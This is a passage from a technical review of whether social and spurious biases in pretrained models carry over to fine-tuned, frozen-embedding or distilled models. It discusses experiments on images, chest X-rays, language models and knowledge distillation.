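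Dullerud and colleagues trace the CelebA result to the darkest skin tone, which accounts for less than 1% of the photographs. With so few examples, the network probably learned little about these faces apart from their skin tone, and PARADE discouraged it from using that. The researchers suggest combining PARADE with extra sampling of small groups. The result also shows that an embedding can become fairer by measures applied to the embedding itself while the classifier built on it becomes less fair.

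### Cues that are missing from the new data

Salman and colleagues start from a reason why bias could persist even if the developer retrains every weight. In a linear classifier that outputs a probability, each training example changes the weights in proportion to this gradient:

(predicted probability − label) × features

Training on an example doesn't change the weight of any feature that is zero in that example. Suppose the source gives a weight of 2 to the presence of a yellow square, and none of the target's training images contains one. The weight will still be 2 after training, and it will affect the answer when a user submits an image with a yellow square. More generally, if there are fewer training examples than features, training always leaves the weight on some combinations of features unchanged. Weight decay, a common setting that gradually shrinks all weights, would weaken this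 effect.

To test the idea in real networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a source on them. They then adapted the source to a range of other image datasets. They measured how often adding the square to an image that the target had classified correctly made it give a wrong answer, and compared this with a target built from a clean source. They also created sources with more natural biases:

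- In photographs of cats and dogs, people appeared with dogs but never with cats. The target's training data contained no people.
- In CelebA, 80% of the young faces were women and 80% of the old faces were men. The target's data had equal numbers of old and young faces within each gender.

Finally, they looked for cues that an ordinary ImageNet model, with no planted bias, relied on. A chain-like pattern made the model more likely to answer "chain-link fence", and a yellow circle had the same effect for "tennis ball". They laid these patterns over images from CIFAR-10, which has neither class.

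| Cue in the source | Target's training data | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Bias persists | Persists, but less |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly over classes | Persists in part | Removed |
| People with dogs | No people | Persists | Persists |
| Gender linked to age | Age balanced within each gender | Persists | Persists |
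| Fence or ball pattern | CIFAR-10 | Persists | Persists |

The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts, without giving numbers, but their direction is clear. With the fence pattern, for example, the adapted models' answers shifted heavily towards particular classes, while the answers of models trained only on CIFAR-10 stayed almost evenly spread. That comparison meets the definition of inheritance, although it doesn't separate the effect of these particular cues from that of ImageNet training in general. The experiments with planted biases do isolate the effect of each bias, because each biased source has a matching source without the bias.

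The number of source images with a yellow square did not consistently affect how much bias the target inherited. A developer therefore can't assume that a cue that is rare in the source's training data will have little effect.

### What full fine-tuning changes

The contrast is sharpest in the second row of the table. When the target's data included yellow squares unrelated to the label, retraining every layer removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not. This fits the argument from gradients. Once squares appear in the training data, training can reduce their influence. But if the earlier layers are frozen, training can only reweight features that may already mix the square with signs of a dog.

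Full fine-tuning may also be more effective than the main experiments suggest, since most of them used the small ResNet-18. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square test with other architectures, all of them transferred the bias with frozen features, but all were more resistant than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) put more weight on the target's own data in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, and think that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because in the CelebA experiment the link between gender and age persisted after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces. It persisted possibly because the source and target had the same task, telling old faces from young ones, so the target could reuse the source's biased rule almost unchanged. The signs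 of age and gender in a face may also be harder to separate than a dog and a yellow square.

Freezing the pretrained weights makes the adapted model more likely to inherit the source's bias, but a fully fine-tuned model can still inherit it. Full fine-tuning seems to remove bias best when the new data contain the cue without its misleading link to the label, and when the network can easily distinguish that cue from the features it needs.

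### Frozen embeddings of chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides a more realistic test, because labelled images are scarce and developers often rely on foundation models, large models trained for reuse in many tasks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined a model whose company let outsiders submit X-rays and receive embeddings, but not retrain it. The researchers trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the model's embeddings of 76,205 X-rays, and compared them with a standard image network fully fine-tuned on the same X-rays.

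Each model's score was its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For women, the three classifiers scored 6.8% to 7.8% below their average when identifying X-rays with no disease, and for Black patients they scored 10.7% to 11.6% below average when detecting fluid around the lungs. These gaps were substantially larger than those of the fully fine-tuned network. The more complex classifiers did not remove the gaps, which is what one would expect if the embedding had lost the relevant information.

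However, the two systems also differed in design and in their earlier training data, and the frozen one was less accurate for every group. Glocker and colleagues say only that freezing may explain part of the difference. They also argue that if embeddings separate patients by sex or race, a classifier will probably learn different rules for each group.

That last argument is now common. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that a simple classifier could predict patients' sex, age and race from a frozen chest X-ray model, and suggested this could explain why the model missed disease more often in some groups. Tests from 2026 give the argument less support.

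*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random one without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Linear classifiers could identify sex from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.942, and distinguish Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83. Yet removing the linear signal for sex lowered the AUROC for detecting disease by less than 0.001, and removing the signal for race lowered it by 0.0015.

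The average gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups hardly changed either, falling from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how findings appear and how common they are. Part of the gap is probably chance, since the best and worst of the four groups are picked separately for each finding. Averaged over all findings, the groups' scores ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

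These results are consistent with the example of overlapping clusters. In that example, the embedding separated group B's labels poorly, and removing information about group membership would not have helped. An audit that checks only whether a classifier can predict race from an embedding could therefore miss this defect, or report one where none exists.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, got a different result for age. They erased the linear signals for age, sex and race from a frozen model's embeddings and measured how often classifiers labelled sick patients as healthy. The gap in this rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points, but only from 13.6 to 10.1 with another model. The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues, who included age in a similar test and found no overall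 reduction in the AUROC gaps. If an embedding ties youth to health, it can raise the "healthy" score of all young patients by about the same amount. This causes more missed diagnoses at a fixed cut-off but doesn't change how young patients rank against each other, so their AUROC stays the same.

Adding a more powerful classifier doesn't reliably close the gaps. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, kept RAD-DINO frozen but read features from several of its layers, not only from its final embedding. This improved detection of all eight findings and raised AUROC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855, so the final embedding alone must have lacked some useful information or held it in a form that was hard to extract. But the racial gaps for pneumonia tended to grow, while those for lung lesions shrank.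 Classifiers that used only the early layers had some of the largest gaps, even though those layers contained the weakest signal for race.

Some information may be missing from the embeddings altogether. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tested five frozen models and used a fully fine-tuned network to check that the signs of small lesions were present in the images. If a disease tends to produce smaller lesions in one group of patients, this loss would put that group in the position of group B. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) notes that a new linear classifier can't change the representations beneath it, and that detecting rare diseases often requires retraining some or all of the network.

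This recent work has largely not tested whether such retraining would also narrow the gaps between patients. Gupta and colleagues kept their network frozen throughout, as did Askari and Golnari. Kim and colleagues adapted one model with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a network's weights. By one measure, the number of dimensions the embeddings effectively used fell from 0.514 to 0.152 of the maximum. The embeddings had clearly been reorganised, but Kim and colleagues thought a single experiment was too little to show whether the adaptation changed how the model used information about patients.

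## The view that the target's own data decide its bias

Fine-tuning every weight of a source model can, in principle, overwrite any bias it had. Some researchers conclude that the new task's data then explain most of the target's bias, and that correcting the source is largely wasted effort. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) make this case for language models in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Wang and Russakovsky make the milder claim that image models do inherit bias, but that modest changes to the new data can offset it. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, reduce bias during fine-tuning because they consider correcting it during pretraining impractical for large models.

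The reasoning is that the source and target models often learn from similar data. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a model can learn from those biographies alone to link nursing with women. Removing the link from the source model beforehand would achieve little, because fine-tuning would teach it again.

### Changing the source

Steed and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters that learned by filling in missing words. They fine-tuned it for two tasks. The first was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, covering 28 occupations. The text contained no pronouns, but the researchers knew whether each biography had originally used "she" or "he". The second was to judge whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, using nearly 130,000 comments. For this task, they measured bias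 for 50 terms such as "gay" and "Muslim".

| Task | Bias in the source | Bias in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | How much more an occupation raises the probability of "she" than of "he" in a sentence such as "she is a nurse" | True positive rate for "she" biographies, divided by the rate for "he" biographies |
| Toxicity | How negative the model's suggested words are in a sentence describing, say, a Muslim friend | False positive rate for harmless comments that mention the term, divided by the rate for all harmless comments |

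If bias passes from source to target, changing the source should change the target. Steed and colleagues changed it in three ways. They replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, added random noise to the word embeddings, or applied a debiasing method called SentDebias:

h′ = h − γ × Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

Here h is a word's embedding, the vectors vⱼ are directions that encode the bias, and ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ is how far the embedding extends along each direction. Setting γ = 1 removes the embedding's components along these directions, and the researchers tried values of γ as high as 50.

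In the occupation task, none of this made much difference. A classifier with no pretraining had a pattern of bias across occupations that correlated at 0.93 with the pattern in the ordinary fine-tuned model. After SentDebias at γ = 50, the correlation was 0.96. The debiased model still recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often when their biographies had used "he". A correlation would stay at 1 if every gap halved, but the published charts show that the gaps also stayed about the same size. This is close to a finding of no inheritance, because the target was about as biased as a model without a source. The target was also more accurate, at 86.3% compared with 80.4%.

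The toxicity results are less clear. Without pretraining, the correlation was 0.64 and the typical bias was modestly smaller, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. The two classifiers are also hard to compare, because the one without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate and the pretrained one was 94.3% accurate.

### Separating the source from the new data

In the unmodified model, source bias and target bias did go together, with a correlation of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues used a regression to find out whether the new data accounted for this:

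log(target bias) = β₀ + β₁ × source bias + β₂ × dataset bias + controls

Dataset bias is the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she", or the share of a term's mentions that are toxic. β₁ estimates how target bias varies with source bias when dataset bias is held constant, and β₂ estimates how target bias varies with dataset bias when source bias is held constant.

| Task | β₁ without dataset bias in the regression | β₁ with it | β₂ |
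|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.043 | −0.068 | 0.485 |
| Toxicity | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.650 |

For occupations, the new data account for the correlation. Once the regression includes dataset bias, the coefficient on source bias turns slightly negative, and the regression explains 50% of the variation, up from 3%. Across all the pretrained versions of the model, a 10-point rise in the share of "she" biographies is associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of true positive rates, while a large change in source bias is associated with a change of only 0.5%.

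The toxicity figures support the view less well. Adding dataset bias to the regression hardly changed the source's coefficient, so the new data can't be what links source and target here. Steed and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in source bias goes with a 3.7% rise in false positives, compared with 6.3% for a 10-point rise in toxic mentions. Those figures pool several versions of the model, and the unmodified model's coefficients give nearly equal rises of 5.9% and 6.5%. With another measure of source bias, the source's coefficient fell from 0.399 to 0.292 once dataset bias was included and was no longer statistically significant, but that test had only 50 data points.

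### Why equal numbers were not enough

Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he", but the pattern of bias barely changed (a correlation of 0.94). The share of "she" biographies seems to be a sign of bias in the data rather than its cause, since equal numbers don't change how people write about female and male surgeons.

The source still mattered when Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the toxicity data. A classifier without pretraining then lost its original pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09), but the pretrained one kept it (0.93). Steed and colleagues note that their model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Since the new data no longer contained such terms, the association must have come from pretraining. This agrees with the experiments by Salman and colleagues in which a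 cue was missing from the target's data.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated most of these experiments with BERT, a similar model with 110 million parameters. Again, changes to the source had little effect, dataset bias had the larger coefficient in both tasks, and balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies didn't help. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's embeddings. In the pretrained model, this reduced the gap for every occupation. They write in their abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a significant effect on bias. The experiments support this for deleting gendered words, but not for rebalancing.

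Reweighting has also had limited success in tasks without a demographic element. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) used it to weaken the links between individual words and labels in three language datasets. On two of them, fine-tuned models still showed very strong evidence of relying on those words. Networks trained from scratch on the same data relied on them too, so pretraining was not necessarily the cause. On the third dataset, only the networks trained from scratch relied on them. A bias can therefore come mainly from the new data and still be hard to remove by adjusting those data.

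### Small changes that worked on images

Wang and Russakovsky had more success with rebalancing. They fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50 to recognise 11 attributes in CelebA's photographs of faces, and measured bias as the gap in false positive rate between women and men. They compared a source model trained to classify gender with three control sources trained on other attributes, such as wearing a hat. With 1,024 training images, the gender source produced a more biased target than any control for four of the 11 attributes.

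Models were more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly linked to gender in the new data, when gender was easier to detect than the attribute, and when there were few images. The choice of source stopped mattering at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. But on a set of everyday photographs chosen for its strong gender skew, the difference between sources grew when the number of images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Wang and Russakovsky suspect that the model kept the biased cue because the skew made it useful.

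To test a remedy, they began with data in which women made up only 20% of the faces with bags under the eyes. They then raised this share, either by adding different images while keeping the total at 1,024 or by giving existing images different weights. The test set stayed at 20%. These are the results with MoCo, a widely used source and the most accurate of those they tried:

| Women's share of faces with eye bags | AUROC, different images | Gap in points, different images | AUROC, reweighted | Gap in points, reweighted |
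|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

A shift of 10 points removed a quarter to two fifths of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The result was similar for chairs in everyday photographs, where the gap fell from 2.4 to 0.2 points with no loss in AUROC. With only 128 faces, larger shifts were needed.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) points out that several studies attribute an improvement to debiased data without checking whether fine-tuning on the original data would have had the same effect. Wang and Russakovsky's comparison avoids this problem because both models received the same amount of fine-tuning. But it doesn't show that the bias they removed came from the source. A model fine-tuned on data in which 80% of the faces with eye bags are men would learn to link eye bags with gender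 from that data alone.

Their other experiments isolate the source's effect better. They fine-tuned models on 128 photographs of household objects, 90% from a collection dominated by richer countries and 10% from Dollar Street, a more geographically diverse one. A model pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy on Dollar Street, counting an answer as correct if the object was among the model's top five guesses. A model pretrained on geographically diverse images reached 13.1%. Raising Dollar Street's share of the fine-tuning data to 20%, about 13 more photographs, helped more than changing the source did, lifting the ImageNet-based model to 21.7%.

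The remedy was less reliable on faces. Each test involved a trait, such as brown hair, that one source had learned to recognise and another had not. Raising the share of positive examples with that trait from 10% to 30% closed the gap between the two sources in six of 12 tests with 128 images, and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

### Ten image encoders and one language model

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, studied a more recent kind of system. Developers often connect a CLIP model, which embeds images and text in a shared space, to a language model so that the language model can answer questions about pictures. Ramos and colleagues measured social bias in 29 CLIP models, then chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only a small connecting network, keeping both the CLIP model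 and Phi-3 frozen.

They then measured bias in how well the ten systems answered questions and wrote captions, and computed 28 rank correlations between bias before and after adaptation. A rank correlation is 1 if the models come in the same order on both measures and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Most of the correlations were weak, and the strongest, 0.61, was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). A CLIP model that performed better on lighter-skinned people did not reliably lead to a system that also performed better on them.

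Ramos and colleagues explain this by convergence. Because Phi-3 is frozen, every connector has to translate its CLIP model's embeddings into a form Phi-3 can already use, and the translations end up alike. On their measure, the average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 afterwards. If the ten adapted systems are nearly identical, the remaining differences in bias may be mostly chance.

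The explanation is plausible, but the measure isn't conclusive. It compares models by the similarity each one gives to every pair of images, so it would also rise if the connectors made Phi-3's inputs more alike for all images. Ten systems could also converge on the same bias, and some of that bias could come from Phi-3, another source, which the experiment didn't vary.

### Weak correlations and hidden transfer

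With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the CLIP study could have detected only a strong relationship. Noise makes detection harder still:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of source measure × reliability of target measure)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4. Measures of bias can be very unstable. In the CLIP study, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures of guitars. For language models, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that training after pretraining often reduces openly expressed bias but leaves implicit bias in place. A study's conclusion can therefore depend on which kind it measures.

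Even with perfect measures, a comparison across models can miss inherited bias. Suppose ten sources all link nursing with women about equally strongly, and all ten targets keep the link. If the small differences between sources don't predict those between targets, the correlation will be near zero even though every target inherited the bias.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used the same measure on each model before and after adaptation: how much more often it matched "he" than "she" to each of 40 occupations. In two pretrained models, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 with that in their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. Average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in one and from 30.9% to 29.5% in the other. They suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations partly because those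 studies used different measures for source and target.

These high correlations don't prove transfer either. In Steed and colleagues' occupation task, the biases of a pretrained classifier and one that had never been pretrained correlated at 0.93, because both learned from the same biographies. A pattern of bias can also persist while the average bias shrinks. Sivakumar and colleagues put 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes into a model's prompt, choosing more of them from the occupations with the most bias. Average bias fell from 27.8% to 15.1%, but the new pattern still correlated with the original at 0.91.

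Swapping the fine-tuning data between sources is a more direct test. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two language models on each other's instruction data as well as their own. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models fine-tuned from the same source had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. The main runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, but fully fine-tuned versions of two other models gave the same result.

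Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, report more mixed results. They asked a model to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, at each stage of its training. The share of questions with preferences that survived a change of wording rose only from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of training, while the share with preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Later training thus added many wording-dependent preferences but mostly left the persistent ones as they were.

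Other swap experiments support the view that the new data decide the bias. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned several language models to judge the sentiment of Bengali text. Some datasets always produced a bias towards the same gender, religion or nationality, whichever model was fine-tuned. The results may depend on how directly the new data relate to the bias. Sentiment data can attach positive and negative labels to sentences about particular groups, whereas general instructions rarely address how a medical statistic is framed.

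### Why frozen embeddings gave the opposite result

Steed and colleagues, Baksi and colleagues, and Wang and Russakovsky all retrained the whole network. Dullerud and colleagues froze the embeddings and trained only a classifier. The encoders in the CLIP study were also frozen. A connector can rearrange a CLIP encoder's embeddings to suit Phi-3, but it can't restore details that the encoder discarded.

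The studies also covered different biases. The biographies contained the same stereotypes as RoBERTa's pretraining data, and there were enough of them for a model to learn those stereotypes from scratch, so cleaning the source could do little to help. The cues that Salman and colleagues planted were often absent from the target's data. A developer can expect the target's data to affect the model's bias more than the source does when those data are plentiful and cover the relevant groups and cues.

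Acting on this view also requires data that the developer can measure and change. Wang and Russakovsky needed a gender label for every face. For text, Baksi and colleagues offer a partial substitute for such labels, a score based on word embeddings that identified the subject's gender in 96% of the biographies, but rarer or less visible attributes may have no such proxy. A hospital with few X-rays from a small group of patients may be unable to collect more, and a developer who adapts a model only by prompting has no fine-tuning data to correct. Such cases help explain why *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still recommends debiasing the source, citing earlier work by Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021).

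## The view that distillation can make a small model fairer

A small model trained alone is often less fair than a large one trained on the same data. It can't learn as many patterns, and the ones it misses may be those it needs for less common groups. If the large model has learned them, a student that imitates it may learn them too. Proponents of this view accept that students copy their teachers, but they think copying helps because the teacher is often the fairer of the two models.

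### Smiles, toxic posts and coloured shapes

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Mohammadshahi and Ioannou in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They compared teachers, undistilled students and distilled students on three datasets, training each model five times from different random starting weights. They raised the distillation temperature in steps from 1 to 10.

- On CelebA, a ResNet-50 taught the smaller ResNet-18 to detect whether a celebrity was smiling. Only 22% of the training photographs showed people not labelled "young".
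- On HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, the language model BERT-Base taught the smaller DistilBERT to identify toxic posts. The groups were posts that did or didn't refer to gender, or to race, so this test concerns topics and not the people who wrote the posts.
- On Trifeature, the set of synthetic images described earlier, a ResNet-20 taught a much simpler network to recognise shapes.

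The table gives the differences between groups in percentage points. The last column is for T = 10, except for toxic posts, where T = 9.

| Task and groups | Measure | Teacher | Undistilled student | Distilled, T = 1 | Distilled, high T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, by age | Equalized odds | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 4.98 |
| Smiling, by age | Demographic parity | 9.41 | 10.60 | 9.97 | 8.86 |
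| Toxic posts, by gender | Equalized odds | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | Demographic parity | 1.10 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 0.76 |
| Toxic posts, by race | Equalized odds | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |
| Toxic posts, by race | Demographic parity | 1.64 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 1.16 |
| Shapes, by colour | Equalized odds | 0.00 | 2.81 | 1.67 | 1.01 |
| Shapes, by colour | Demographic parity | 3.64 | 4.12 | 3.75 | 3.10 |

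The distilled student was fairer than the one trained without a teacher in every row. On faces and posts, distillation at temperature T = 1 made little difference to equalized odds, and most of the gain came from raising T. Average accuracy changed much less, rising on CelebA from 92.0% without a teacher to 92.6% at T = 10.

The student also beat its teacher in five of the eight rows, but four of those five measure demographic parity. On the synthetic shapes, its lower demographic parity gap is not an improvement, because the teacher made no errors and the student could only get below the teacher's 3.64 points by making mistakes. On equalized odds, the student beat its teacher only on posts about gender, by 0.35 points.

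The gains shrink above T = 10. On CelebA, the equalized odds difference rose from 5.12 at T = 20 to 5.52 at T = 30 and 6.05 at T = 40, by which point the gain over training without a teacher had almost disappeared. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou report the gaps but not each group's error rates, so the narrower gaps could partly reflect more errors for the better-served group. This is unlikely to be the main cause on CelebA, where average accuracy rose slightly.

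### Moving towards the teacher

Another of their experiments suggests why the gaps narrowed. It used ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. They divided each class's accuracy by the model's overall accuracy and tested whether this ratio differed between two sets of five models. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes had a statistically significant difference.

| Temperature | Student's overall accuracy | Classes that differ from the teacher | Classes that differ from the undistilled student |
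|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.9% | 314 | 77 |
| 5 | 69.9% | 218 | 190 |
| 10 | 70.8% | 86 | 408 |
| 20 | 70.2% | 77 | 427 |
| 40 | 69.0% | 238 | 223 |

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou describe no correction for running 1,000 tests at once. At their threshold, about 50 classes would differ by chance, so the counts of 77 and 86 are not far above chance. The distilled student did well and badly on roughly the same classes as the undistilled student at T = 2, and on roughly the same classes as the teacher at T = 10. A pair of vision transformers showed the same shift.

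The student moves towards its teacher as the temperature rises, at least up to about 20. In the fairness experiments, the teacher was fairer than the undistilled student on every measure, so moving towards it narrowed the gaps. In the FairFace experiment by Ojha and colleagues, the teacher was less fair than the undistilled student, and distillation widened the gap. The views that students copy bias and that distillation improves fairness may therefore describe the same mechanism with different teachers. This mechanism could also help explain why Lukasik and colleagues found harm in subgroups where the teacher was unreliable.

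A short proof in *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) makes the connection exact for demographic parity with two groups:

Student's gap ≤ teacher's gap + d₀ + d₁

Here d₀ and d₁ are the differences between the student's and the teacher's average predictions in each group. The upper limit holds because the student's gap combines the teacher's gap with the student's departures from the teacher's group averages, so it can't exceed the sum of their sizes. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of the teacher's gap − d₀ − d₁. If the student's average prediction is within 1 point of the teacher's in both groups, a teacher with a gap of 10 points produces a student with a gap between 8 and 12, and a teacher with a gap of 2 points produces a student with a gap of at most 4.

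The limits don't determine where in that range the student ends up. Cheng and colleagues found that students of partly debiased teachers tended to be more biased than their teachers. For distillation to help, the teacher, or several specialised teachers, must serve the disadvantaged group better than the student would alone, and the student must be able to imitate them closely.

### Why a high temperature is not a correction

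It is tempting to read these results as showing that a high temperature removes bias by softening the teacher's prejudices. But the standard method softens the student's probabilities too, and the two changes cancel out. From the softmax formula, the odds between two answers depend only on the difference between their raw scores:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / T

The teacher in the earlier example gave "nurse" 30% for a female doctor. If "doctor" gets the other 70%, the probabilities at T = 10 become 48% for "nurse" and 52% for "doctor". A student that matches them exactly at T = 10 must have the same difference in raw scores as the teacher. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the student gives the teacher's original 30% and 70%. If the developer softened only the teacher's probabilities, the student would keep the 48% and 52%, but it would also be less confident about everything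 else, including what the teacher had learned correctly.

Temperature matters because real students don't match their teachers perfectly, and it affects which mismatches training corrects most strongly. With two possible answers and the usual T² multiplier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw score is T × (student's probability − teacher's probability), with both probabilities taken at the raised temperature. The table shows only the size of this gradient, not its sign.

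| Probabilities at T = 1 | Pull at T = 1 | Pull at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 60%, student 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Teacher 99.9%, student 99% | 0.009 | 0.53 |

At T = 1, training concentrates on the first case, where the two models give different answers. At T = 10, the second case influences training more, even though the models already agree. A high temperature therefore makes the student match the teacher's exact confidence, even in easy cases. That would fit the ImageNet counts, though Mohammadshahi and Ioannou didn't test this explanation.

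They attribute the weaker results above T = 10 to soft targets that are almost uniform and contain little information. Their published loss formula has no T² multiplier. If their training omitted it too, each rise in temperature would have reduced the teacher's influence as well as softening its targets, which may also have weakened the results.

Other experiments don't support T = 10 as a generally good choice. When Mason-Williams and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduced the accuracy gain and didn't stop the student from picking up the teacher's errors. In *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, Frank and Davis (2026) link the best temperature to other choices, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating weights) and how the teacher was pretrained and fine-tuned.

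One method in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tries to pass on less of the teacher's bias by raising the temperature only for training examples it flags as hate speech. If the student uses the same temperature on those examples and closely matches the teacher, it would reproduce the teacher's bias there too.

### Fairer students of less fair teachers

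Movement towards the teacher can't explain every gain in fairness. Chai, Jang and Wang (2022), in *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation*, obtained fairer students from teachers that were less fair than an undistilled student. Their method was meant for developers who have no data on race or sex, so neither model used such data to correct for bias. They deliberately let the teacher, a large network, overfit, and used a ResNet-18 as the student. The table shows equalized odds differences in points.

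| Task and groups | Teacher | Undistilled student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 39.6 | 38.3 | 21.3 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by sex | 34.4 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| Income (New Adult), by race | 17.8 | 14.4 | 10.3 |
| Income (New Adult), by gender | 24.5 | 18.8 | 12.2 |
| Attractiveness (CelebA), by gender | 31.5 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Gender (CelebA), by age | 17.5 | 17.3 | 10.1 |

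The distilled student was fairer than both the teacher and the undistilled student in all six tests, but its accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 points lower than the undistilled student's. The comparison with the teacher is less certain. On COMPAS, a set of records of criminal defendants, the teacher's accuracy was 84%, while every student's was near 64%. A difference that large suggests the teacher's figures may include results on its training data.

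Chai and colleagues credit the soft labels themselves, and an experiment without a teacher provides good evidence for this. New Adult contains people's actual incomes, so the researchers could replace the yes-or-no label "earns over $50,000" with a number based on how far the income is from that line. Someone just above it would get a label near 0.5, and the highest earner would get 1. The equalized odds difference by gender fell from 16.7 to 12.4 points, with accuracy unchanged at about 85%. Random numbers on the correct side of 0.5 reduced it only to 15.6. Soft labels therefore helped mainly when they showed which cases were borderline.

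Their explanation is that soft labels change how much each example counts. For two possible answers at T = 1, a soft label changes the loss by

α × (y − q) × s

where y is the true label (1 or 0), q is the teacher's probability for the positive answer, and s is the student's raw score for the positive answer minus its score for the negative one. Take a positive case with q = 0.7 and α = 0.8. The loss rises by 0.48 if the student is right with s = 2, and falls by 0.48 if it is wrong with s = −2. Chai and colleagues conclude that training shifts its attention from cases the student gets wrong to difficult ones it gets right, and that disadvantaged groups are more likely to benefit.

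This account is only loosely right, because training responds to the slope of the loss, not its size. In the example, the soft label weakens the pull towards the positive answer by the same amount, 0.24, whether the student is right or wrong. The soft label stops the student from becoming very confident in a case where the teacher was uncertain. If a cue such as gender helps most in borderline cases, weaker targets there would reduce the benefit of relying on it. That could explain the fairer results, but nobody has tested it in these experiments.

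Raising α generally reduced the equalized odds difference further, though results fluctuated somewhat on COMPAS and New Adult and accuracy fell slightly. In the experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, a higher α also passed on more of the teacher's errors. A developer can't tell in advance which effect will be larger, so they need to test α on each group.

### Repairing the damage from pruning

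Pruning makes a network smaller by removing individual weights or groups of them. It can keep average accuracy high while lowering accuracy on some classes, and distillation seems to limit this damage. Blakeney, Huish and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simon Says* on CIFAR-100, after removing up to 90% of the training images for 15 of the 100 classes. They pruned a network by 45%, with and without distillation from the original network during pruning. The most effective combinations added a form of feature distillation to ordinary distillation.

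| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the five rarest classes | Unevenness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | 77.2% | 50.0% | 0.0093 |
| With ordinary distillation | 78.1% | 68.9% | 0.0034 |
| With ordinary and feature distillation | 77.1% | 75.8% | 0.0019 |

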